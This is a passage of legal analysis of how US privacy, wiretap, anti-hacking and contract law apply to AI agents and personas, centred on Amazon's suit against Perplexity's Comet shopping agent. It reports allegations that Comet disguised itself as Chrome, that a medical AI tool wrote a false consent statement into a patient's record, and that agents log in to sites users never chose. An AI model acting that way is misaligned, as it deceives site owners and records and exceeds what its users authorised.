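The scale at which AI can operate strains the theory further. Hoffa risked trusting one companion, and most people were unlikely to meet an undercover officer because the work took up officers' time. Landis could visit Everett's page a few times a week. An AI persona could befriend thousands of people, read every post and answer at any hour. If everyone "assumes the risk" of that, hardly any group that admits new members is safe from police monitoring. Gaziano warned that government surveillance of social media can discourage people from talking and associating freely, and his approach of weighing all the circumstances would allow courts to consider scale.

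Under the Delaware approach, a defendant would struggle to raise the point because he could challenge only his own acceptance of the request, not the thousands of others. The mosaic theory might not help him either, since someone who posts for friends has chosen to share in a way that Chatrie had not. The misplaced-trust rule would probably cover an AI persona for now, although the reasons behind the rule are a weak justification for mass use.

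In *Commonwealth v. Dilworth* (Gaziano, 2024), a Massachusetts court held that the state's equal-protection test for traffic stops also covers police monitoring of social media. The defendant had spent three years seeking information about Boston officers' undercover Snapchat accounts because he suspected that they chose whom to watch by race. The police had mostly used Black and brown avatars, according to the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2024). Prosecutors refused to disclose the account details, and the court upheld the dismissal of the charges. The clinic had argued in a brief that such monitoring lets police investigate whole communities cheaply, without suspecting any individual.

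The court applied the test in *Commonwealth vs. Nathaniel Rodriguez* (Gaziano, 2025). Lowell detective Matthew Krug had created a Snapchat account with a "nonwhite" name and avatar. He wanted as many friends as possible, partly so that the account would not look like spam, and was not looking for particular suspects. One friend posted a video of himself firing a gun from a car. Records showed the race of five people whom Lowell police had charged after monitoring Snapchat. All five were nonwhite, compared with about half the city's population. The department had no written policy on social media monitoring.

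Prosecutors replied that Krug had not known Rodriguez's race when they became friends. Gaziano answered that an officer who doesn't know a person's race can still discriminate by targeting a group partly defined by race. He found enough evidence to infer discrimination and sent the case back for a hearing, where the court will exclude the evidence unless prosecutors offer a race-neutral reason. Police using an AI persona would have to choose its name, its face and the accounts it approached, and in Massachusetts a defendant could use those choices as evidence of discrimination.

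### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act also binds private parties such as employers and data companies. It forbids accessing a communications service without authorization and obtaining messages in electronic storage. People whose messages are taken this way can sue. Federal law makes an exception for systems configured so that their messages are "readily accessible to the general public". The Act also lets a user of the service authorize access to messages they sent or were meant to receive.

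*Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (9th Cir. 2002) shows how the two exceptions work. Robert Konop, a pilot, ran a password-protected website that criticised his employer. He kept a list of eligible colleagues, and his terms barred management. A vice president got in by using the names of two pilots on the list, with their permission. The Ninth Circuit allowed Konop's claim under the Act to proceed because the pilots could authorize someone else only if they were "users" of the site, and the evidence did not show that they had ever used it.

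A password does not always make a site private. In *Snow v. DirecTV* (11th Cir. 2006), a website's owner had forbidden DirecTV's representatives to enter, but anyone could register and click to accept the terms. The court held that his complaint did not describe a site closed to the general public. By that reasoning, a forum that accepts every applicant has little protection under the Act, even if it hides its threads from visitors who haven't logged in.

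*Ehling v. Monmouth-Ocean Hospital Service Corp.* (D.N.J. 2013) held that the Stored Communications Act covers friends-only Facebook posts because the user has limited their audience. Deborah Ehling, a nurse with about 300 Facebook friends, sued after her employer used one of her posts against her. She lost because a colleague on her friends list had taken screenshots and voluntarily given them to a manager. The California Supreme Court likewise held in 2018 that restricted posts do not become public simply because a user has many followers.

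Managers who press an employee for access are in a weaker legal position than the manager in *Ehling*. In *Pietrylo v. Hillstone Restaurant Group* (D.N.J. 2009), a restaurant worker gave managers her password to a private MySpace group because she feared trouble if she refused. A jury found the company liable, and the judge let the verdict stand.

The Ninth Circuit also considered permission obtained by deceit in *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004), where it compared the Act to the law of trespass. A busybody who enters a house by posing as a meter reader is a trespasser, but a restaurant critic who poses as an ordinary diner is not. A company's AI persona that joined the epilepsy group as a fellow patient would resemble the false meter reader, because the group admits people based on that claim. A persona with a blank profile in a group that asks no questions would be more like the critic.

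The exception for authorized users usually covers an agent directed by a user. A member who regularly reads the group can probably let an agent read the same posts under this Act. A member who joined but never opened the group is closer to the pilots in *Konop*. Whether the platform may still shut the agent out is a separate question under the CFAA.

The Act mainly prohibits unauthorized access, so it gives the woman little help once someone has entered the group lawfully. If a member's agent copied all the group's posts and the member sold the copy, the woman would face the same obstacle as Ehling, because the posts were intended for that member.

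### Wiretap law and AI assistants that listen

The federal Wiretap Act covers communications while they are being sent. Konop lost his wiretap claim because the vice president had read stored pages rather than intercepting them in transit. An agent that opens yesterday's thread therefore raises questions under the Stored Communications Act, while software that transcribes a call as people speak raises them under wiretap law. Valihura drew a similar line when she noted that police need a court order to wiretap a live conversation but may read what a false friend sees.

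Under the federal one-party consent rule, a participant may record a conversation, or let someone else record it, without telling the others, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. About a dozen states, including California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Washington, generally require everyone's consent when a conversation is private. People on a call are often in different states. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied its state's stricter rule to a firm that had recorded calls with Californians from its office in Georgia, a one-party state. California law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, which makes class actions attractive.

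AI assistants complicate these rules because it is unclear who is listening. If the software is only a participant's tool, like a tape recorder, no outsider has overheard anything. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal judge in California took this view of a company that recorded visits to its client's website. Other judges treat the vendor as a third party if it could use what it collects for its own purposes, even if it doesn't.

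The choice between these tests decided an early ruling on AI. The plaintiffs in *Ambriz v. Google* had called the customer service lines of companies such as Verizon, where Google's software transcribed the conversation and suggested replies to the human employee. In February 2025 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case because the plaintiffs alleged that Google was capable of using the calls to improve its own AI models. That August, another California judge allowed much of *Taylor v. ConverseNow* to proceed, a case in which the AI system itself took a customer's telephone order for a Domino's pizza. Both rulings came before trial, when judges assume that the facts in the complaint are true.

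AI meeting assistants can transcribe people who never chose to use them. Justin Brewer, who had no account with the transcription company Otter.ai, sued it in August 2025 after its software transcribed a Zoom meeting he had joined. His complaint alleges that Otter recorded him without his consent and used such recordings to train its models. A lawsuit filed that December against a competitor, Fireflies.AI, alleges that its assistant collected participants' voiceprints in violation of Illinois's biometric privacy law.

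Medical conversations have produced similar complaints. In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego over an AI tool that recorded consultations and drafted doctors' notes. He alleges that nobody asked for his consent to the recording, which California law required, and that his record included a statement that he had given it. If that is true, the software added a false statement to his record.

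The rules below apply when the reader is a police officer or a private party acting alone. The platform may generally look at what it stores, but the Stored Communications Act limits when it can pass on the contents.

| Where the words appear | Protection against the police | Protection against private parties |
|---|---|---|
| Open page | None against reading it, though selecting people to watch by race can violate equal protection | None under the Stored Communications Act |
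| Forum that anyone can join | Probably none against an officer who signs up | Usually none under the Act, following *Snow* |
| Closed group or friends-only post | Little against an officer the user accepts as a friend. Police need a warrant for the platform's copy, if judges follow Cogburn | The Act covers outsiders who enter without authorization, but a member can pass posts on |
| Live call or meeting | Police generally need a court order unless a participant consents | Federal law requires one participant's consent, and some states require everyone's |
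| Direct message | Police generally need a warrant for the provider's copy, following *Warshak*. The sender has no protection for the recipient's copy under *Delgado-Rivera* | Wiretap law covers the message in transit and the Act covers it in storage, but the recipient can pass it on |

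## Who decides whether an agent may enter a website?

Even when a member may lawfully send an agent into a closed group, the platform's owner may object. American companies have often used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to keep out software they did not invite. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, ruled on an AI agent that shops on Amazon. It held that the shopper, not the agent's maker, is probably the one who enters Amazon's computers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to consider how federal law applies to such agents. The ruling is narrow, and website owners can still turn agents away by other means.

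### What an owner must prove

Congress passed the CFAA in 1984 to protect computers that held national security or financial data or that the government used. It later extended the Act to any computer used in interstate commerce, which covers practically every web server. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, but it also lets people and companies sue over their losses. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Judge Milan Smith listed what a company such as Amazon has to show:

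1. The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
2. The defendant had no authorization to do so, or exceeded it.
3. The defendant obtained information that way.
4. The computer is one that the Act protects.
5. The resulting losses came to $5,000 or more within a year.

Website owners can usually prove easily that a visitor obtained information from a protected computer, because loading any page does that. The $5,000 threshold can be easy to reach too. The trial judge in Amazon's case counted the hours Amazon's staff spent building tools to detect and block the agent, but the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether such costs qualify. Most earlier disputes were about authorization, and AI agents have added a dispute about who accessed the computer.

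### A platform can overrule its users

Power Ventures ran a website where people could see their contacts from several social networks on one page. Users gave it access to their Facebook accounts, and in a 2008 promotion it had messages about itself sent to their friends. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. Power switched to other addresses and continued.

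In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Power violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. Before the letter, Power could reasonably have thought that its users' consent was enough, but afterwards it needed Facebook's permission as well. The judges compared Power to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which can throw him out despite the friend's permission.

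The court put some limits on this power. Breaking a website's terms of service does not by itself violate the CFAA, and neither does getting around an IP block, since a blocked visitor may not realise that the owner has refused them. But the company in this case had received a letter that made the refusal clear. For an agent that works inside a user's account, the platform's refusal therefore seems to be final once it has written to the agent's maker.

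### Open pages have no gate

The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a woman's number plate in a police database that he was allowed to use at work. Six of the nine justices held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the database was open to him even though his reason for using it was improper. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the gates to a system, or to a particular part of it, are either up or down, so a person either may enter or may not. In a footnote she left undecided whether a contract or policy can be a gate, or only a technical barrier such as a password.

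The following year the Ninth Circuit applied this idea to open web pages. hiQ Labs collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers analyses of their own staff, including predictions of who was likely to leave. LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter much like the one Facebook had sent Power. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the court thought the letter probably made no difference, because anyone could open a public LinkedIn profile, whereas Facebook kept its data behind a login. LinkedIn therefore had no gate to lower. The court was deciding only whether to protect hiQ temporarily while the case continued, so hiQ had to raise serious questions rather than prove its case.

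LinkedIn argued that it was also protecting its members, many of whom had chosen a setting that stopped it from announcing changes to their profiles. An employee might want that setting to keep an employer from noticing profile updates made before a job search. The judges saw little evidence that people who make their profiles public still expect privacy in them. But the judges were weighing LinkedIn's interests against hiQ's, and the employees whom hiQ assessed were not parties to the case. A website's owner decides whether to put up a gate, so the lack of one doesn't show whether collecting those profiles was fair to the people in them.

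### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity, an AI company, released its Comet browser in 2025. Comet runs on the user's computer, as Chrome does, and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for something from Amazon, Comet requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next, and Comet follows them on the user's machine. Smith took the clearest account of this from a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others, who stressed that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

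Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the Amazon Store, and it repeated this afterwards. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site. The Assistant worked inside signed-in accounts and did not identify itself in its user-agent string. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity designed Comet to pass for Google Chrome. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to block its own customers because it wanted to advertise to them.

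Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's similar computer access law. Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, indicated that the case was close but granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. Following *Power Ventures*, she found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The injunction required Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's protected systems, destroy the data they had obtained there and certify its compliance, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. It never took full effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

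### Why the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon

On appeal, Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has entered the store. Amazon answered that Perplexity's servers, unlike Safari, determine what to click, and that Perplexity should be responsible for the results. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested a third comparison, in which the user hands Perplexity the key and Perplexity goes in. Stockopedia quotes Tung as saying that much of the case depended on "the proper analogy".

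Smith, writing for a panel that included Tung, adopted something close to Perplexity's comparison. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the Assistant is a tool rather than a person. The remaining question was whether Perplexity had used the tool to access Amazon's computers. In *Van Buren* the Supreme Court had said that access means entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity received screenshots from the user's browser and sent back instructions, but Smith thought that this did not amount to entering Amazon's servers, and that the user had entered them with the Assistant's help.

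Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity was trespassing, its customers might be guilty of helping it, and Smith doubted that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an AI browser. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. California's law defines access more broadly, but it too applies only to a person who gains access or causes it.

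Amazon relied on *Power Ventures*, in which the company was held liable for automated actions that users had approved. Smith answered that the judges in that case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had analyzed only authorization, so they never decided the point now in dispute. Perplexity relied on *Meta Platforms v. BrandTotal* (2022), which involved a browser extension that recorded what Facebook sent to its users during their ordinary browsing. The trial judge found that BrandTotal had not accessed Facebook's computers by collecting data already on the user's machine. Smith did not rely on that case either, because the Assistant appears to do more than record passively.

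The opinion is least convincing when it infers who is responsible from where the machines are. Perplexity's servers choose the individual steps, and a person can surely enter a building by steering a device through its door from somewhere else. Smith accepted that, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that amounted to entry, but gave no test for how much control that would take. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the rule of lenity, which is a good reason for caution about a criminal statute but a weaker guide to who should answer for an agent's conduct in general, a question Smith expressly did not decide.

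### Agents the ruling may not cover

Smith's description of Comet does not fit an agent whose browser runs on its maker's own machines. ChatGPT Work's cloud browser runs this way, so OpenAI's computers contact the website directly, and they do so inside the user's account if the user has signed in. A website owner could argue that this is much closer to what Facebook faced with Power Ventures. The version of ChatGPT that works in a user's own Chrome tabs looks more like Comet. Two agents from the same company, carrying out the same request, could therefore stand in different legal positions because of where the browser runs, and the user might never notice the difference.

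Another difficulty arises when a more independent agent chooses the website itself. In August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case before 11 judges. Its main argument, as MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports, is that the user never chose to visit the store. A user may ask only for paper towels, and Perplexity's software then picks Amazon, presents the user's stored login and clicks through the secured pages.

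This objection is stronger for an agent that gathers information than for one that shops. Someone who has signed in to Amazon through Comet can hardly be surprised when it shops there. But suppose a man asks an agent to find out what it can about his new neighbour, and the agent uses his login for a local parents' group. If he counts as the one accessing every site the agent selects, he may be responsible for a visit he knew nothing about. Yet the CFAA covers only intentional access, and he did not intend that visit. On this reasoning, perhaps neither he nor the agent's maker would be liable under the Act, even though a program had logged in to the group and read its members' posts.

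Smith also did not decide the question of authorization. *Power Ventures* remains the law in the Ninth Circuit, and a platform can still withdraw permission its users have given. Since the user is now the one who enters, Amazon could presumably direct its refusal at the user. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, wondered whether Amazon could bring CFAA claims against Perplexity's customers. Smith's worry about criminal liability makes such claims unattractive, but the opinion does not rule them out.

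Goldman also recalled Ticketmaster's 2007 case against RMG, a company whose software helped brokers grab scarce concert tickets. As he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software and RMG helped disguise their requests, yet RMG lost. Goldman expects judges to look closely at what each provider does behind the scenes, which he thinks will produce inconsistent results and expensive defences.

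Owners can bring other claims. In a footnote, Smith wrote that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. Owners can also sue for trespass to chattels, and Pattison and colleagues contrast two cases on how much harm that claim requires. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a judge stopped an auction-comparison company from running a crawler that produced about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a man had sent mass emails to thousands of Intel employees, and California's supreme court rejected Intel's claim because the messages had neither damaged nor impaired its servers. A single shopper's agent would rarely do enough harm to support a claim, but a million such agents might.

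### Amazon's next moves

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit for en banc review, arguing that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review and that the panel's opinion could dominate an area of law with few precedents (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review*, 2026). The court rejected the request on 10 September, so the August ruling stands (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

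Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that conflicted with what Perplexity's own servers did. Smith confined the holding to the record on appeal, so new evidence about the servers could reopen the question of access. Chesney had already set the trial for 27 September 2027 (Miller, 2026, *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*).

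Amazon also acted without waiting for the courts. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the product. Shoppers using Muse saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating conditions the shoppers had accepted. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that the agent could use passwords without seeing them. As Constantin points out, Amazon based both moves on contract law rather than hacking law.

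Under the Ninth Circuit's opinion, Perplexity probably does not break anti-hacking law when its customers use Comet on Amazon. But the opinion does not give users a right to bring their agents to a website, or require Amazon to let Comet in.

### Should a login be enough?

Law professor Orin Kerr proposed a simpler rule in his 2016 essay *Norms of Computer Trespass*. He would treat access as unauthorized only when the owner requires visitors to authenticate themselves, for instance with a password, and the visitor is neither the authenticated user nor that user's agent. Anyone could visit a page that doesn't require authentication, a position the Ninth Circuit later took in *hiQ*.

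Comet would also pass Kerr's test, and for a clearer reason than the one Smith gave. The customer has logged in and the Assistant acts for the customer, so Amazon's warnings to Perplexity would not make the visit a crime. It would not matter whose computer ran the browser, so the odd distinction between Comet and a cloud browser would disappear. The paper towel argument would become a question about what the user had asked for, and judges already know how to decide whether someone acting for another person exceeded their instructions.

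The rule is harder to apply in cases like *Power Ventures*, where the messages that Power sent to its users' friends advertised Power itself. An agent that shops for its user while collecting material for its maker is likewise acting for both. Kerr's rule would also give a site owner no claim under anti-hacking law against an agent that overloads the site while faithfully following a user's instructions. The owner would have to turn to contract, trespass or a technical block.

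A piece in the Digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* argues for a presumption that a user's agent is authorized. The presumption's effect would depend on what a website owner had to show to overcome it. If a plain refusal were enough, Amazon would have overcome it before Comet was released, and courts would return to the rule in *Power Ventures*. If owners had to give good reasons, someone would have to decide which reasons count.

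### Delegation, transparency and proportional restriction

Pattison and colleagues propose three principles for what the law should become. The first is delegation, which means that people entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authenticated agent, because the agent claims no access of its own. They compare the agent to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot, since blocking the surrogate also blocks the patient.

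One objection is that platforms may already forbid customers to share accounts with other people. Pattison and colleagues reply that a friend who borrows a login gets something the friend would otherwise have had to pay for, whereas an AI agent gains nothing for itself and would never have become a customer. That is true of the software but less obviously true of its maker. Perplexity received screenshots from inside customers' accounts and was competing in the shopping market, where Amazon sells its own agents. Pattison and colleagues partly address this by treating it as a breach of the user's trust if an agent collects training data on the side, but a platform cannot easily check whether that happens.

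The second principle, transparency, requires platforms to disclose which agents they block and why, and agents to identify themselves and the people they act for. Where a person could have visited anonymously, Pattison and colleagues would let the agent show that someone had authorized it without revealing who. Comet fails this test if Amazon's account of the facts is right. Amazon does fairly well, since it openly stated its refusal in advance. But an agent that identifies itself to Amazon is easy to block, so Perplexity had good commercial reasons not to identify Comet. Other companies will have the same reasons unless the law also limits what website owners may do with the information.

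The third principle, proportional restriction, is meant to set that limit. An owner could restrict agents only in response to a concrete risk, supported by evidence such as past incidents or safety tests. The restriction would have to help reduce the risk, go no further than necessary and do more good than harm. Acceptable reasons include server costs, fraud, safety and other people's privacy. Protecting the platform's competitive position would not be acceptable, and protecting its advertising revenue might not be either.

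Amazon's blanket ban would probably fail this test on the evidence that Smith reviewed. Amazon said the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, but Smith considered that harm too abstract. Perplexity said Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the security risks. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. Requiring the agent to identify itself, or the customer to confirm each purchase, would be easier to justify. However, Smith weighed this evidence to decide whether an injunction was fair, and current law does not require Amazon to justify its terms in this way.

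### What retailers and publishers say in reply

According to Constantin, an Amazon spokesperson defended the owner's right to exclude agents by telling Bloomberg that food delivery apps respect a restaurant's choice not to take part and that agents should do the same. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because a delivery app adds the restaurant to its own marketplace, while Comet uses an account the customer already has with Amazon.

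Pattison and colleagues acknowledge that American law generally imposes no duty to help rivals, as the Supreme Court affirmed in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). They want Congress or the states to change the law, and mention the AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft that Senator Mark Warner released in June 2026. In the meantime, they suggest the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could act against platforms that secretly degrade agents while advertising full access. Such action would not help against a notice as explicit as the one Muse's users saw.

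The concern about security and server costs is better founded. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. By one estimate, crawlers collecting training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic as user-directed agents in 2025. A site owner who cannot tell the two apart has good reason to block both. This is the best argument for making agents identify themselves, and it weakens the case for Perplexity's decision not to identify its agent.

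Agents that skip advertisements can harm some website owners more than others. Pattison and colleagues note that the law already lets people use ad blockers, and they see no reason to treat an agent differently. When an agent buys something on Amazon, the company can't show the customer advertisements but still makes the sale. A news site whose article an agent reads and summarises may earn nothing from the visit, so Amazon's case is a poor guide to what such publishers are owed. Pattison and colleagues expect licensing deals and small automatic payments by agents to replace the lost income, though they concede that independent publishers could lose their advertising income before such schemes mature.

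Some online spaces have reasons other than money to keep agents out. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist, built on Anthropic's Claude, began writing and editing Wikipedia articles. Volunteers quickly spotted it and banned it after it identified itself as an AI. Pattison and colleagues approve of the ban because many such agents could overwhelm the people who check the articles. They would also let support groups exclude agents, as an exception that needs a specific justification.

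An online epilepsy group could justify excluding AI agents because its members describe their seizures to people they believe are also patients. Under current law, the group's owner can refuse agents without such a reason. The members have no comparable power. If the owner welcomes agents, or if one member sends an agent that the owner never detects, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) gives the other members little recourse.

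## Do terms of service and robots.txt bind an agent?

The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity weakened anti-hacking law as a way to keep agents out, so website owners now depend more on rules they write themselves. Terms of service can bind a visitor as a contract. American judges also enforce some technical barriers and protect servers from harmful traffic. Robots.txt has mostly remained a convention, which programs follow because their operators choose to.

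### How a website's terms become a contract

A contract needs agreement from both sides. Judges usually enforce "clickwrap" terms, which visitors must accept by ticking an "I agree" box before they can continue, even though hardly anyone reads them. "Browsewrap" terms, which are linked at the foot of the page and treat merely using the site as acceptance, are harder to enforce. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a customer to browsewrap terms, although the link appeared on every page and close to the checkout buttons. Browsewrap terms bind visitors only if they know about the terms or the site displays them so prominently that a reasonable person would notice.

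Repeated visits to a site can give a company knowledge of its terms. Verio, a web services company, sent software to Register.com's database every day to find people who had just registered a website name. Each answer came with conditions that barred using the data for mass marketing. Verio argued that it saw the conditions only after it had received the data. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, compared Verio to someone who takes an apple from a roadside stand every day and sees the price sign on the way out. That person can claim ignorance the first time, but not after that. A company that sends agents to the same site thousands of times will likewise struggle to claim that it never noticed the terms.

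A program's click usually counts the same as a person's. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. A federal statute from 2000 also requires the program's action to be legally attributable to the person it would bind. So if a user tells an agent to open an airline account, and the agent ticks the box to accept the airline's terms, the user has probably accepted them.

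The 1999 Act was written for programs that work within preset instructions. Its comments say that AI might one day let programs act autonomously, and that judges could then interpret the law accordingly. An agent that chooses its own websites raises this question of interpretation. If a man asks only for paper towels and his agent opens an account with a shop he has never heard of, a judge would have to decide whether his request covered accepting the shop's terms.

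Browsewrap is harder still. An agent that fetches a page's HTML receives the link to the terms and can read them in seconds. The site's owner could argue that this gave the user notice, and the user could reply that nothing appeared on his screen. The law generally treats an employer as knowing what a human employee learns on the job, but the Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's assistant a tool rather than a person, so that rule may not extend to agents.

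### Visits without an account

Bright Data, an Israeli company, sells scraped data and the tools for collecting it. It offered a dataset of 615 million Instagram records, with names, biographies, follower counts and business email addresses, for $860,000. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued the company in January 2023 because Meta's terms forbid automated collection and the sale of data obtained from its services.

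Bright Data had accounts on both platforms, which it said it used only for advertising, and it conceded that the terms applied while those accounts were open. In December 2022 it closed the accounts and told Meta that it rejected the terms. It kept scraping data that anyone could see without logging in.

In *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), Judge Edward Chen of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Bright Data. Facebook's terms govern "your use" of its products, and Chen took "use" to mean what account holders do while logged in. Visitors without an account see a link to the terms only when they start to sign up. Facebook's 2009 terms had covered visitors "whether or not you are a registered member", but the company later removed those words. Meta argued that anyone who loads a Facebook page uses its servers. Chen accepted that both readings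 were reasonable and chose Bright Data's, partly because judges interpret an unclear standard-form contract against the company that wrote it.

A platform could respond by rewriting its terms to cover every visitor. That would address Chen's argument about the wording, but not his more basic point that terms cannot bind people who have had no chance to see and accept them. The platform would also need a notice that visitors could hardly miss.

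Meta's terms did little to protect the people whose profiles Bright Data had sold. Meta showed that Bright Data had once supplied Instagram data that was not public at the time, and argued that this was evidence Bright Data had logged in. Judge Chen replied that the data could have been public earlier, before the user changed a privacy setting. That was a fair answer to Meta, but it also means that people who make their profiles private cannot take back the copies scrapers already hold.

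Companies that accept a site's terms are in a weaker position than Bright Data was after it closed its accounts. hiQ, which scraped LinkedIn profiles, won early rulings under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). But when the case returned to Judge Chen, he ruled for LinkedIn on breach of contract, according to *Game On! Bright Data Scores Major Victory in Web-Scraping Dispute with Meta*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog. In November 2022 he held that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and by hiring contractors who created accounts under false identities. hiQ could still raise defences at trial, including that LinkedIn had known about the scraping for years. The case ended the next month, when hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn.

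As with hiQ, the terms apply to a user-directed agent that works inside its user's account, because the user has accepted them. A platform will rarely sue one customer over a breach, but it can close the account. Pattison and colleagues report that X's head of product threatened to ban anyone who experimented with such agents on the platform.

### When copyright law overrides the contract

Federal copyright law, which already governs who may copy most of the text and images that people scrape, may override even a valid contract. Section 301 of the Copyright Act pre-empts state-law claims that enforce rights equivalent to a copyright owner's. The law firm Skadden (2024) explains that judges look for an "extra element" that makes the state claim different in kind from a copyright claim, and that appeals courts disagree about whether a contractual promise is enough. In 2022 the Second Circuit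 ruled that it was not enough when Genius, a song-lyrics website, accused Google of breaching its terms by copying its transcriptions.

Judge William Alsup reasoned differently in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), in which X, formerly Twitter, sued Bright Data for scraping and selling its users' posts. Under the doctrine of conflict pre-emption, he considered whether enforcing X's terms would obstruct what Congress intended copyright law to do. X's users own what they post and only license it to the company. If X could stop everyone else from copying the posts, it would gain a power to exclude that belongs to its users. Alsup thought this would let X "entrench its own private copyright system", and he dismissed the case. The law firm ZwillGen's *How Artificial Intelligence is Shaping Web Scraping Litigation* (2026) quotes that phrase. Another firm, Frankfurt Kurnit, notes that he also drew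 on the Ninth Circuit's warning in hiQ's case about "information monopolies" over data that companies do not own.

Reddit has done better with its suit against Anthropic, filed in a California state court in June 2025. It alleged that Anthropic had scraped its users' discussions to train Claude, and it deliberately made no copyright claim. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that these were really copyright claims, but Judge Trina Thompson sent it back on 30 March 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026) reports that she found in each of Reddit's five claims an element that a copyright claim does not require. Reddit's agreement, as Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* explains, restricts the methods visitors may use to reach its content and protects its infrastructure from strain, which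 copyright law does not do.

The two rulings differ mainly because the judges asked different questions. Thompson applied section 301, which compares the parts of two legal claims, and a contract claim nearly always has a part that a copyright claim lacks. Alsup considered what enforcing X's contract would do. *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, welcomes Alsup's approach because it avoids a long series of Ninth Circuit decisions that reject section 301 as a defence to contract claims.

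Thompson had to decide only whether the dispute belonged in federal court, and a defence based on federal law does not normally put a case there. Anthropic can presumably still argue in state court that Reddit's terms conflict with copyright policy, so her order weakens Alsup's reasoning less than it appears to.

Other trial judges have disagreed with Thompson more directly. Reddit also sued Perplexity and SerpApi, which sells scraped search results, in New York. Judge Paul Engelmayer held there that federal copyright law displaced Reddit's claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition. He reasoned that bypassing a technical barrier did not make those claims qualitatively different from copyright claims, whereas Thompson had thought it did. None of these judges' rulings binds the others, so an AI company cannot safely assume that copyright law will free it from a website's terms.

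Thompson treated Reddit's claim about its promises to protect its users' privacy as involving an interest separate from copyright. The users cannot enforce that interest in this lawsuit. Reddit sells licences for their posts to Google and OpenAI, which is part of why it objects to Anthropic's scraping. The woman who wrote about her seizure on an open forum would likewise depend on the forum's owner to enforce its ban on automated collection, and the owner might prefer to sell a licence.

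### robots.txt is a request

While terms of service address people, robots.txt addresses programs. Martijn Koster, a software engineer, proposed it in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued a formal version in 2022. The file sits at a fixed address on each site, and a well-behaved crawler reads it before it fetches anything else. A forum's owner might write:

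```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /forum/
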